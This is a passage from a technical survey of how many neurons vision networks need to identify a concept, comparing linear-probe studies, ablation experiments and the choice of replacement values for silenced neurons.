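The median is 40 filters, or 16% of the layer. The jump from sheep to birds may be mostly an effect of the grid, since 50 and 51 filters would appear in the table as 50 and 80. The gap between people and cows is too large to explain this way.

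A classifier may need many filters to identify a concept even when one filter detects it well. One of the few filters that resemble a grandmother cell responds to bicycles, yet the classifier still needs 35 filters to identify them. The others presumably help the classifier recognize bicycles that the best filter misses and rule out other objects that the best filter also responds to.

The counts also depend on the network's training. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test after fine-tuning AlexNet (training it further) on the PASCAL classes. The count fell for 13 classes, stayed the same for six and rose only for dogs, from 30 to 35. The count for cows fell from 100 to 50.

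Fine-tuning had a larger effect in the last fully connected layer before the output, which has 4,096 neurons. Before fine-tuning, the number of neurons needed to identify a class ranged from 8 for TV monitors to 40 for eight of the classes, with a median of 36. Afterwards, the median was between 7 and 8. Cars and people needed only 2 neurons each, while sofas still needed 40. The layer did not require larger sets of neurons, despite having 16 times as many to choose from.

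Agrawal and colleagues also compared the top 50 filters of each class with those of every other class. They report little overlap, with more between related classes. Two random sets of 50 from 256 filters would share about ten filters (19.5%) on average. The classes must still share filters, because twenty lists of 50 have 1,000 places, so the average filter appears in about four lists. A fixed size of 50 also suits some classes poorly, because it includes many filters that aren't needed to identify "person" and omits some that are needed for "cow".

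### From 20 classes to 1,189 concepts

PASCAL contains only objects. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended the procedure to 1,189 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. They used Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 labelled images, and again mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They averaged each map, trained a logistic regression on all the filters, kept the $F$ filters with the largest absolute weights and trained new weights for those alone. They tried 16 values of $F$ (called $k$ here) from 1 to 128 and scored the results by balanced accuracy.

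In the fifth convolutional layer, average accuracy levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories of concept, and near 15 for scenes. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that the average over all concepts levelled off at 40 to 50 filters in other layers too, although the convolutional layers had between 64 and 384. This is close to the median of 40 in the 2014 study, but the two results measure different things. The 40 to 50 range is where an average curve flattens, and that average can include concepts that need 5 filters and others that need 100.

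The count also changes with the task. Fong and Vedaldi trained a second set of classifiers for segmentation, which means marking the part of the image that shows the concept. They switched each filter "on" wherever its response was in the top 0.5% of all its responses, then combined these on/off maps using trained weights. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. It peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

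For materials and parts, the score fell once $F$ rose past its best value. The classifier could ignore extra filters by giving them zero weight, so the fall must come from training. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that learning becomes less stable with more weights to adjust. Among individual classes, scores for airplanes and sofas kept improving as filters were added, those for birds and cows peaked at a small number of filters and then declined slightly, and those for TV monitors declined sharply. Cows had needed more filters than almost any other class in the 2014 classification test, so even for one concept in one kind of network, the number of filters needed for one task does not carry over to another.

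If accuracy rises and then falls as $k$ grows, the smallest sufficient set is also harder to find. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) applies the retraining step to learned features of an image generator and uses a binary search instead of the grid. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible $k$. This takes fewer tests but can miss the smallest sufficient $k$ if accuracy falls at larger $k$.

For 133 of the 1,189 concepts, or about 11%, the best single filter in the fifth layer classified new images as well as or better than the trained combination of all 256. The likely cause is overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training images. The combined classifier had 257 numbers to adjust, one weight per filter and the constant $b$, but 103 of the 133 concepts had at most 20 positive training examples, and all but one had fewer than 100. A lower score cannot mean that the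 combined classifier lacked information, because it could have matched the single filter by ignoring the other 255. In segmentation, a single filter did better for about 24% of concepts in the same layer, mostly rare ones or objects that cover less than 1% of the image.

Overfitting can also make the attribute count too low. If the classifier trained on all the neurons does badly on new images, a small set of neurons can reach 90% of its score more easily. Differences between the two AlexNet studies suggest that the choice of training method can have an effect this large. Agrawal and colleagues got their best scores from the fully connected layers, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's classifiers did worse on those layers than on the last convolutional ones. One possible reason Fong and Vedaldi give is that the 4,096 units in each fully connected layer were harder to optimize over.

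Another problem is that a whole-image classifier can use a concept's surroundings to identify it. When Fong and Vedaldi compared the weights learned for different concepts, the classification weights for "wheel" most resembled those for headlights, cars, bicycles, roads and license plates, several of which merely tend to appear near wheels. The segmentation weights for "wheel" most resembled those for bicycles, motorbikes, carriages, wheelchairs and water wheels. A count of the neurons needed to classify an image as containing a wheel may therefore include neurons that respond to roads.

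### Transformers and other later networks

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, not convolutional networks like AlexNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. A series of blocks then updates the tokens, and an extra token collects information for the final decision. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested small sets of neurons in DeiT-III, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, each with a layer of 3,072 hidden units.

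Zhang took 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each and recorded the units' responses at the extra token. For each class and block, Zhang ranked the units by AUROC on half of the images, then used the same half to train a logistic regression on the top $k$ units to tell that class from the other 99. Zhang tested the classifier on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

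In blocks 1 to 6, the best unit alone gave an average AUROC of 0.782, and eight units gave 0.884. Classifiers on blocks 7 to 11 did better, reaching 0.963. The test left out the first block, which is numbered 0. These figures come from a copy of the network that Zhang had trained for two more rounds as a control in a pruning study. The extra training made important units in the last block less informative on average, so the original network might do somewhat better.

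The figure of eight units is not comparable with AlexNet's median of 40 filters, because the two studies used different scores. A classifier with an AUROC of about 0.96 might accept 90% of the images of its class and 10% of the others. In Zhang's test, that would mean 45 correct images and 495 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the accepted images would show the class. Average precision, the score used in the 2014 study, would then be low.

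Another approach chooses the neurons and trains their weights in a single step. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this with ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose last layer before the output has 2,048 neurons. They trained a new output layer for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, adding the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i w_i^2+\alpha\sum_i |w_i|\right),$$

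which combines the L2 and L1 penalties in proportions set by $\alpha$. As $\lambda$ increases, more weights become exactly zero. Wong and colleagues found accurate output layers that used only about 20 neurons per class. The one they studied most closely scored 72.2% on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for the original.

The figure of 20 understates how many neurons affect each decision. The network picks the class with the highest score, so whether it outputs "zebra" also depends on the scores for horses, tigers and every other class, each of which has its own set of about 20 neurons. A classifier for a single concept, by contrast, gets all its evidence, for and against, from one top-$k$ set.

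The count can be even lower if the network can be retrained. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on a type of classifier that typically uses at most five neurons per class, all with equal weight. After neurons are assigned to classes, further training of the network adapts them to those classes. The limit of five was chosen with human readers in mind. It shows that a network can learn to work with so few neurons, but not how few an existing network needs. A single neuron may also respond to unrelated things. In a network trained on both birds and cars, Norrenbrock and colleagues got the best results by splitting each neuron's response into an average of two parts.

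All these methods try to choose good neurons. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, instead picked neurons at random from the last layer before the output and trained a linear classifier on them. They used networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on other image collections. The table shows roughly how many random neurons are needed to reach 90% of the ceiling, calculated from their results.

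| Network (neurons in the layer) | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Pets, 37 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Flowers, 102 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (384) | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ResNet-18 (512) | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| VGG-16 (4,096) | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

These numbers are for telling all the classes in a collection apart, so they are not attribute counts for one concept. They do show that a small set of neurons can score well even when it is chosen at random. In VGG-16, a random 5% of the layer was enough to tell ten classes apart. A top-$k$ set is therefore evidence of a good ranking only if it scores higher than random sets of the same size.

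Average accuracy can also hide failures on individual concepts. Nanda and colleagues found that dropping neurons reduced accuracy mostly on a few classes. A random set of neurons that reaches 90% of the ceiling overall may therefore identify some classes almost as well as the full layer does and others much worse.

### Presence and use

The main objection to these counts is that a new classifier shows what information the neurons contain but not whether the network uses it, as in the zebra example at the start.

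Wong and colleagues' experiment shows how large the difference can be. Their new output layer and the original one received the same 2,048 responses. The researchers tested each layer with only its ten largest weights, then with only the remaining weights.

| Output layer | All weights | Ten largest only | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Retrained | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

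The retrained layer gets nearly all of its accuracy from the ten largest weights and loses most of it without them. The original layer's evidence is spread so widely that neither its ten largest weights nor the remaining weights alone come close to the full layer's accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the retrained layer would greatly underestimate how many neurons the original network uses.

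Zhang's study also found that thousands of components contributed to decisions about classes that a few units could identify fairly well. Besides training probes, Zhang searched the original network for the smallest set of components that still reproduced its decisions about a class when average values replaced all the others. These sets contained 15% of the network's 74,160 components on average, or about 11,000. They span all 12 blocks and include several kinds of component, so the figure is not directly comparable with eight units from one layer. It also depends on how strongly the search penalizes size. With a stronger penalty, Zhang found sets about half as large that matched the network's decisions equally well.

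Neurons outside the top-ranked set may also carry information about the concept. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) compares language-model neurons selected to predict false statements with 250 random sets of the same size from the same layers. The selected neurons did better when the sets were very small, but random sets of a few hundred neurons recovered much of the same signal. The paper concludes that the selected neurons are an efficient way to read the information, but not the only place it is found.

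A new classifier can show whether the neurons' responses contain information about a concept, and that may be exactly what the researcher wants to know. Someone who wants a small classifier that uses little computation for a new task needs to know how many stored responses are enough, whether or not the original network relied on them. A new classifier can also test for the many concepts that the original network has no output for. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for example, has no output for "green" or "wood", so researchers can't silence some of its neurons and measure how well its output still identifies those concepts.

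Even for that narrower question, the count covers only information that a weighted sum can extract, a limit that Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge. A linear classifier would fail, for example, on the pair of neurons from Amjad and colleagues that identifies a concept only jointly. A more flexible classifier might need fewer neurons, but it would also do more of the identifying itself.

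## Switching neurons off inside the trained network

Ablation avoids the main weakness of a probe, because it tests the network's own later layers with their original weights.

### The two tests

1. Rank the neurons of one layer for the concept, using training images.
2. Run new concept and contrast images through the intact network. Its score is the ceiling.
3. Run the same images again, but set the response maps of the chosen neurons to zero at every position before the next layer receives them. (Zero is one of several possible replacement values.)
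4. Let the later layers finish with their original weights, and record the new score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random sets of the same size.

In removal ablation, the silenced neurons are the top $k$. In keep-only ablation, they are all the others. If $h(a)$ is the list of the layer's responses to image $a$ and $F$ is the rest of the network, both tests compute

$$F\big(m\odot h(a)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $m$ contains a 1 for each working neuron and a 0 for each silenced one. Keeping only 20 of 512 neurons is therefore the same operation as removing the other 492. With every neuron silenced, the later layers receive the same input for every image and give the same output, so balanced accuracy is 50%.

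A high keep-only score shows that the top-$k$ set is enough for the later layers to separate the concept from the contrast set, but not that it is the only such set. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call a set of components "the" mechanism behind a behaviour once they have shown that changing them changes the behaviour, although other sets may work equally well.

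Nor does a high score mean that the reduced network behaves like the original, since two networks can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different photographs. Hadad and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the outputs themselves to match:

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta.$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the reduced one, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. The condition must hold for each test image and for every slightly altered version $z$ of it. Neural network verification software proves that it does.

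A low keep-only score is harder to interpret. The silenced neurons may have carried necessary evidence, or the later layers may perform poorly because their input is mostly zeros, unlike anything they received in training.

If removing the top-$k$ set lowers the score sharply and removing random sets does not, the network depends on something in that set. If removing the top-$k$ set has no effect, the network may still use those neurons, because others may be able to replace them.

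Both tests need contrast images. A damaged network that outputs "zebra" for every photograph recognizes all the zebras, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes a removal test that doesn't use contrast images. The researchers marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked a layer's neurons by their association with that region. They then silenced a growing share of the neurons and tracked the average probability of "Birman" on all the Birman test photographs. The order of removal made a systematic difference, so a ranking from one photograph also worked for the rest of the class. But a test on Birmans alone can't show how often the damaged network would mistake another breed for a Birman.

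### Twenty neurons for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues ran both tests on their VGG-16 scene classifier, whose last convolutional layer has 512 neurons and is followed by three fully connected layers. They silenced each neuron on its own, measured the change in balanced accuracy for one scene on the training images, and ranked the neurons by how much it fell. They then silenced groups of neurons and, without retraining the network, tested it on 36,500 held-out photographs, 100 for each of the 365 scenes.

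| Working neurons | Ski resorts against all other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Naming the scene out of 365 (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four neurons for identifying ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four switched off, the other 508 identify ski resorts less well than the top 20 do alone.

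Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene lowered balanced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average across scenes, close to chance. Keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points compared with the full network.

Twenty neurons are enough to tell one concept from the rest, but the last column of the table shows that they are not enough to classify scenes in general. The ranking selected these neurons for their value to ski resorts, so keeping only them removed most of the evidence that separates a kitchen from a bedroom, or a runway from a hangar. The later layers still produced 365 scores, but the highest one was rarely correct. Even so, the accuracy of 2.1% is about eight times the rate for guessing. Ski resorts make up only 0.27% of the photographs, so most of the correct outputs must have been for other scenes. Neurons that respond to snow or trees presumably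 help with some of those.

Removing the same 20 neurons also affected other scenes. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or roughly 250 photographs, of which at most 100 could be ski resorts. Scenes inevitably share some neurons here too, since the average neuron appears in about 14 of the 365 lists. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons important to the most scenes also best matched concepts people can name.

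The score of 77.7% does not show how many false alarms the reduced network produces. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on ski resorts and the recall on other scenes, so this score means only that the share of ski resorts accepted exceeds the share of other scenes accepted by 55.4 percentage points. A network could reach it by accepting about 55 of the 100 ski resorts and none of the 36,400 other photographs, or by accepting about 65 ski resorts and 3,640 other photographs. The second network would be useless for finding ski resorts in a large collection.

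Bau and colleagues chose the number 20 without searching for a minimum. They plotted accuracy for sets of many sizes for ski resorts, but their comparison across scenes used sets of 20 for all 365. The result therefore shows only that, at a threshold of 77.7%, the attribute count for ski resorts is at most 20. A smaller set might also reach that threshold, especially since ablating neurons one at a time can rank duplicates too low.

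The study also supports the ranking without switching neurons off. The researchers altered more than 1,000 photographs, too slightly for a person to see, so that the network output the wrong scene. The neurons whose peak responses changed most were those already ranked as important to the original scene and to the wrong one.

### The damage from a single neuron

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switching off the bed-sensitive neuron described earlier greatly reduced accuracy on two scenes, youth hostels and bedrooms, but barely changed overall accuracy. Each scene counts for only 1/365 of the overall average, so these two losses lowered it by about 0.1 points, half of the total drop.

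Silencing other neurons lowered accuracy on a single scene even more. Without one that responds to waterfalls, the network's accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50 points, and its accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. In the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes, more than half of the neurons each lowered accuracy on at least one scene by over 10 points when silenced, although none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Accuracy on some scenes rose slightly, with no apparent connection to the silenced neuron.

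The worst of 365 changes will be fairly large even for an unimportant neuron, so these losses need a comparison. The researchers randomly rotated the layer's responses, which replaced the neurons with an equal number of random mixtures of them. They set one mixture to zero, rotated the responses back and ran the rest of the network. Silencing a mixture generally did less damage to its worst-affected class than silencing a neuron did. Evidence about particular classes is therefore more concentrated in single neurons than in random mixtures, which is some justification for counting neurons.

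### Silencing the neurons behind "furry"

An older experiment by Escorcia and colleagues started from named properties, such as "furry" and "metallic", instead of classes. They zeroed all the AlexNet responses that their formula used to predict 25 such properties. For comparison, they silenced the same number of random responses in each layer and averaged ten runs. They then measured how often the correct ImageNet category was among the network's five highest scores. Both interventions lowered accuracy, but silencing the responses tied to properties lowered it further, by more than 20 points in some settings.

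These were large cuts. At one setting, the responses for the 25 properties together made up about 20% of the network and more than 80% of its first two fully connected layers. Switching off larger sets left the network unable to classify images at all.

The researchers also silenced the responses for a few properties at a time and ranked the object classes by their loss in average precision. Without the responses for "black", "brown" and "furry", the score for the indri, a lemur, fell by 0.50 and the score for gazelles by 0.33, while the scores for bathtubs and chains rose slightly. Silencing "green", "red", "orange" and "yellow" lowered the scores for butternut squash and bananas. The match between properties and classes wasn't perfect, since the score for the American chameleon, a lizard that is often green, improved.

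Escorcia and colleagues considered the keep-only test but did not run it, because they expected that silencing everything outside such a sparse set would break the network and reveal little. The concern is reasonable when the silenced responses are spread over every layer. Bau and colleagues avoided the problem by silencing neurons in a single layer and leaving the rest of the network intact.

### Core neurons in several layers

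Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, ran keep-only and removal tests both on single layers and on several layers together. Their method works backwards from the output neuron for a class. They cut the photographs that the network assigns to that class into about 2,500 overlapping patches of three sizes, and find the 50 patches that produce the highest responses in the output neuron. Call this list $V$, and let $V^{S}$ be the new list after removing a set $S$ of neurons from the preceding layer. The "core concept neurons" are the set that changes the list most:

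$$\arg\min_{|S|\le\tau}\big|V^{S}\cap V\big|,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest size allowed, normally 16.

Trying every such set would take too long, so Cao and colleagues instead score each neuron in the preceding layer by integrated gradients. Like conductance, this method adds up many small effects, here those of increasing the neuron's response from zero to its actual value. The 16 neurons with the largest absolute scores become the core set. Each of these then becomes a target, with its own core neurons one layer earlier.

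The shortcut is imperfect. The correlation between the score and the change in the list of patches was above 0.6 for single neurons in every layer tested, but weaker for larger groups. Still, in 15,000 comparisons per layer with random groups of the same size, only a few random groups changed the list more than the core neurons did.

Cao and colleagues then tested 50 random ImageNet classes in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. Silencing the core neurons always lowered accuracy more than silencing the same number of random neurons. The largest difference was in GoogLeNet's layer 5a, near the output, where silencing the core neurons cut accuracy to nearly zero and silencing random ones had little effect. In the keep-only test, the networks kept much more of their accuracy with only the core neurons working than with only random ones.

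Set size mattered mainly in the keep-only test. Results were less stable with 4 or 8 neurons than with 16, and the losses became negligible at 20 and 24. Adding 8 neurons to the sets of 16 made almost no difference in ResNet-50. In GoogLeNet it improved accuracy by 25% in one case, when all the other neurons in layer 5b, just before the classifier, were switched off. Sixteen neurons are therefore usually enough, but these tests don't show that 16 is the minimum.

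The limit of 16 also applies to each target neuron, not to each layer. For the layer just before the output, there is one target, so there are at most 16 core neurons. One layer further down, there may be 16 targets with 16 core neurons each, which allows up to 256 neurons, or fewer if the lists overlap. Only the number for the layer just before the output is comparable with the 20 of Bau and colleagues, and even there the networks, classes and scores differ.

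Other methods pick different neurons. Cao and colleagues compared their core sets with sets of equal size from two earlier methods, NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT, which look for neurons important to the network's final output. In ResNet-50, the core sets shared 72% of their members with NeuronMCT's sets but only 49% with NeuCEPT's. In the bald eagle and great white shark examples the team tested, silencing the neurons selected with NeuCEPT did not change the predictions, while silencing those selected with the team's own method changed them substantially.

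A core set can also contain neurons that have little to do with the object itself, so its size can overstate how many neurons detect the object. Among the core neurons for "bee" in ResNet-50, Cao and colleagues found one group that responded to pink petals and another that responded to green backgrounds. These groups responded strongly to many photographs that the network misclassified as bees. Silencing them stopped the network from classifying those photographs as bees, while silencing random neurons made almost no difference.

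### Why the sufficient and necessary numbers differ

In VGG-16, the same 20 neurons nearly pass both tests for ski resorts, but there is no general reason why the number that is enough should match the number whose removal makes the network fail. Suppose $n$ neurons respond to every zebra, and the later layers output "zebra" when at least $q$ of them respond. Keeping $q$ neurons is enough. To make the network fail, a researcher must leave only $q-1$, which means removing $n-q+1$. The two numbers therefore add up to

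$$q+(n-q+1)=n+1.$$

For a given $n$, the fewer neurons the network needs to identify zebras, the more a researcher has to remove to stop it. If any one of 20 neurons is enough ($q=1$), the researcher must remove all 20, but if the network needs all 20 ($q=20$), removing any one is enough.

These extremes correspond to OR and AND gates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses them to show how testing components one at a time can mislead. If either of two components can produce the output, disrupting one has no effect, but restoring one after disrupting both brings the output back. If the output needs both components, disrupting either one removes it, but restoring only one after disrupting both has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of these tests will miss components in one of the two cases.

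A real network can combine both arrangements. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works out the smallest sets of connections for any such combination. The smallest set that reproduces the network's behaviour contains every connection into each AND gate but only one into each OR gate. The smallest complete set, which captures every alternative route to the output, contains every connection into each OR gate but only one into each AND gate. The paper also includes gates that add up their inputs, and both sets need every connection into those.

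The two numbers also differ because a neuron can affect the output on one image and be inactive on another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares silencing a component with copying its response from one input to another. Suppose a snow neuron's response is 3 on a photograph of a ski resort and 0 on one of a beach, and each unit of response adds 2 to the "ski resort" score. Copying the neuron's response from the ski resort photograph to the beach photograph raises the beach photograph's "ski resort" score by 2 × (3 − 0) = 6, which might change the output. Silencing the neuron on the beach photograph changes nothing, because its response is already zero. The paper proves that neither effect limits the size of the other without further assumptions.

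The published cases vary widely. In the CIFAR-10 layer from Amjad and colleagues described earlier, 100 neurons were enough but about 250 had to be silenced, as expected in a layer with many alternatives. For ski resorts in VGG-16, both numbers are close to 20 or lower. If all 512 neurons in that layer had equal influence, as in the zebra example, the two numbers would add up to 513. A total of about 40 would mean that only about 39 neurons had any influence. The neurons actually have unequal influence, but the evidence for ski resorts must still be concentrated in a small part of the layer.

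Training affects this concentration. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes another AlexNet trained on scenes, this time with a random half of the fifth layer's filters switched off in each training batch. The later layers had to learn to use whichever half remained. The finished network was about 2 points less accurate overall, but silencing any one neuron in the fifth layer now did much less damage to recognition of the scene it affected most. Because the evidence was spread across more neurons, more of them would probably have to be removed to stop the network from identifying a scene. In the fourth layer, where all filters had stayed on during training, silencing a single neuron did more damage than before.

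## What value to give a silenced neuron

The next layer needs a value from every neuron, including silenced ones, to compute its weighted sums. The value chosen for a silenced neuron can change the attribute count even when the network, ranking and images stay the same.

Suppose a layer has ten neurons, each connected with a weight of 0.5 to a unit that outputs "zebra" when its total input exceeds 15. Half of the test images show zebras and half show horses. Neuron 1 outputs 6 for zebras and 0 for horses, so its mean across the test images is 3. The other nine output 3 for every image, so they carry no information about the animal. The unit's total input is 16.5 for zebras and 13.5 for horses, so the intact network makes no errors.

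Suppose only neuron 1 is kept. Setting each of the other nine to zero subtracts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from the total, which leaves zebras at 3 and horses at 0. The unit then never outputs "zebra", and balanced accuracy is 50%. Restoring eight of the nine brings zebras to exactly 15, which is still too low, so the attribute count is ten. Setting the nine neurons to their mean instead changes nothing, so the count is one.

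### Zero and the mean

If $v$ is the list of replacement values, the ablated network computes

$$F\big(m\odot h(a)+(1-m)\odot v\big).$$

Zero ablation uses $v_i=0$. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average response over a reference set of images $D$:

$$v_i=\mu_i=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{a'\in D}h_i(a').$$

A neuron's response to an image is its mean level plus a departure from that mean, $h_i(a)=\mu_i+\delta_i(a)$. Only the departure can distinguish one image from another. Mean ablation removes only the departure, while zero ablation removes both parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, points out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network's components.

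The mean depends on the reference set too. If the set contains only zebras, each silenced neuron gets its typical zebra response on every image. Researchers also have to decide how to average a response map. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), for example, uses the mean response at the centre of each map.

In a real layer some weights are negative, so the shifts caused by zeroing partly cancel, but the net shift can still be large in a keep-only test. For example, a layer might have 512 neurons that vary independently, each with a mean response of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If each neuron's weight is randomly 0.5 or −0.5, the input to a unit in the next layer normally has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{512}\approx 11$. Zeroing 492 neurons typically shifts that input by $1.5\sqrt{492}\approx 33$, or three standard deviations. Some units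 then stop responding and others respond to every image, so the layers above receive combinations of responses that never occurred in training. A low score may reflect this shift rather than missing information.

Setting the 492 neurons to their means avoids the shift but leaves too little variation. The 20 working neurons give the input a standard deviation of only $0.5\sqrt{20}\approx 2.2$, so a unit that responds only when its input is 15 above average will almost never respond.

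Despite both problems, the 20 ski-resort neurons in VGG-16 nearly matched the full layer with all the others set to zero. But the shift may partly explain why the same network's accuracy collapsed when it had to name all 365 scenes.

### ReLU and normalization layers

Zero is often an ordinary value after a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. Suppose a neuron responds with 12 to a quarter of the images and 0 to the rest, again with a mean of 3 and a weight of 0.5. Zeroing it changes nothing on three quarters of the images and removes 6 from the next layer's input on the others. Setting it to 3 adds 1.5 on most images and removes 4.5 on the rest, although the neuron never responds with 3. The average size of the change is 1.5 under zero and 2.25 under the mean, but the average squared change is 9 under zero and 6.75 under the mean, so neither value is closer to the original on both measures.

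Morcos and colleagues compared setting silenced filters to zero with setting them to their mean activations, in convolutional networks with ReLUs trained on CIFAR-10. As they silenced more filters, using zero did significantly less damage than using the means, even when each position in the feature map had its own mean. They used zero in all their other experiments.

A ReLU neuron that responds to every image, like nine of the ten in the opening example, never outputs zero naturally. For other parts of a network, zero may not be a special value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the damage from zero ablation and from mean ablation in language models whose units have mean activations close to zero. In GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

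Normalization layers rescale responses, but they don't necessarily undo the shift. In ordinary use, batch normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both stored during training. If the stored standard deviation is 11, a shift of 33 becomes a shift of 3. Researchers can recompute the stored values with the neurons silenced. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026), a repair method for pruned vision networks, first rescales each channel and can also adjust its bias to restore its original mean, using 64 images and no retraining. This is useful for pruning, but an attribute count obtained this way would describe the repaired network, not the original. Morcos and colleagues found that training with batch normalization made networks substantially more robust to losing many filters.

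Layer normalization, common in transformers, calculates a new mean and standard deviation from each token's own numbers. It removes a shift that is equal across all of a token's numbers, but an unequal shift remains and also changes the scale of the neurons that were not silenced. Layer normalization can also shrink changes in output scores even when the classifier's decision changes, so *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) measured lost accuracy in vision transformers instead.

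### Responses from other images

Resample ablation takes the silenced neurons' responses from another randomly chosen image $a'$:

$$v=h(a').$$

If the replacement values come from another image, each is a value the neuron really produces. This removes information about the current image but adds information about the other one. If 20 neurons keep their responses to a zebra and the other 492 take theirs from a photograph of a horse, the later layers may output "horse" even if the 20 would have been enough by themselves. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from the deletion of information, which ablation is supposed to measure. The result also depends on which image supplies the values, so researchers need to average over many draws.

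Taking the replacement values from a closely matched image reduces the conflict. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) cut the object out of a photograph and used an image generator to fill the gap with plausible background. They ran both versions through a vision transformer and gave every connection outside the set under test its value from the edited version. Background information stays available, so this method tests what the network needs to recognize the object itself. If snow helps identify a ski resort and the edit leaves the snow in place, the count can miss neurons that respond to snow.

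Hadad and colleagues object that a finite sample of replacement values can miss a failure at a value close to a sampled one. Their stricter condition requires the output to stay within a fixed distance of the original for every combination of values that the silenced components produce across a continuous range of inputs. In their experiments on vision models, tiny changes broke circuits chosen by sampling. A set of neurons that works with one replacement value may therefore be too small to pass this test.

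### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, fits the replacement values to do as little harm as possible:

$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\ell\big(F(m\odot h(a)+(1-m)\odot v),\,F(h(a))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's. Gradient descent adjusts the constants, starting from the mean. Like zero and the mean, the constants contain no information about the current image.

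Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the image can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Resampling, for example, averages the losses from many constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation therefore comes from the replacement values, not from missing information.

They measured this additional loss in GPT-2-small, a language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much additional loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. When they kept 1,000 connections and ablated the rest, the best set they found with optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best set they found with mean ablation.

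Optimal ablation comes closest to testing whether a set of neurons is sufficient, and it should tend to give the lowest counts. But fitting 492 constants can also correct errors that the intact network makes. If the unit in the opening example needed an input above 17, the intact network would miss every zebra. Raising the nine constants from 3 to 3.2 would bring zebras to 17.4 and horses to only 14.4, so the ablated network would make no errors. Li and Janson limit this problem by fitting the constants to the intact network's outputs rather than the correct labels. The test images should still differ from those used for fitting.

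### How much the choice matters in practice

Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, removed half of the hidden neurons from the feed-forward layers of DeiT-Base, a vision transformer that scores 81.7% on ImageNet. With nothing in their place, which is equivalent to zero, accuracy fell to 26.0%. With the same neurons set to their means, it was 66.4%. The researchers did not need to keep the neurons to do this, because a constant response can be added to the next layer's bias:

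$$b'=b+\sum_{i\ \text{silenced}}w_i\,\mu_i.$$

The comparison favours the mean because the removed neurons were those whose responses varied least, and the expected squared error from setting a neuron to its mean equals its variance. After ten more rounds of training, the two results were nearly equal, at 80.6% and 81.0%, so retraining can largely compensate for a poor replacement value.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) also reports a large difference for register tokens, four extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The study replaced them throughout two small vision transformers and measured ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier.

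| Register values | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zero | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Values from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

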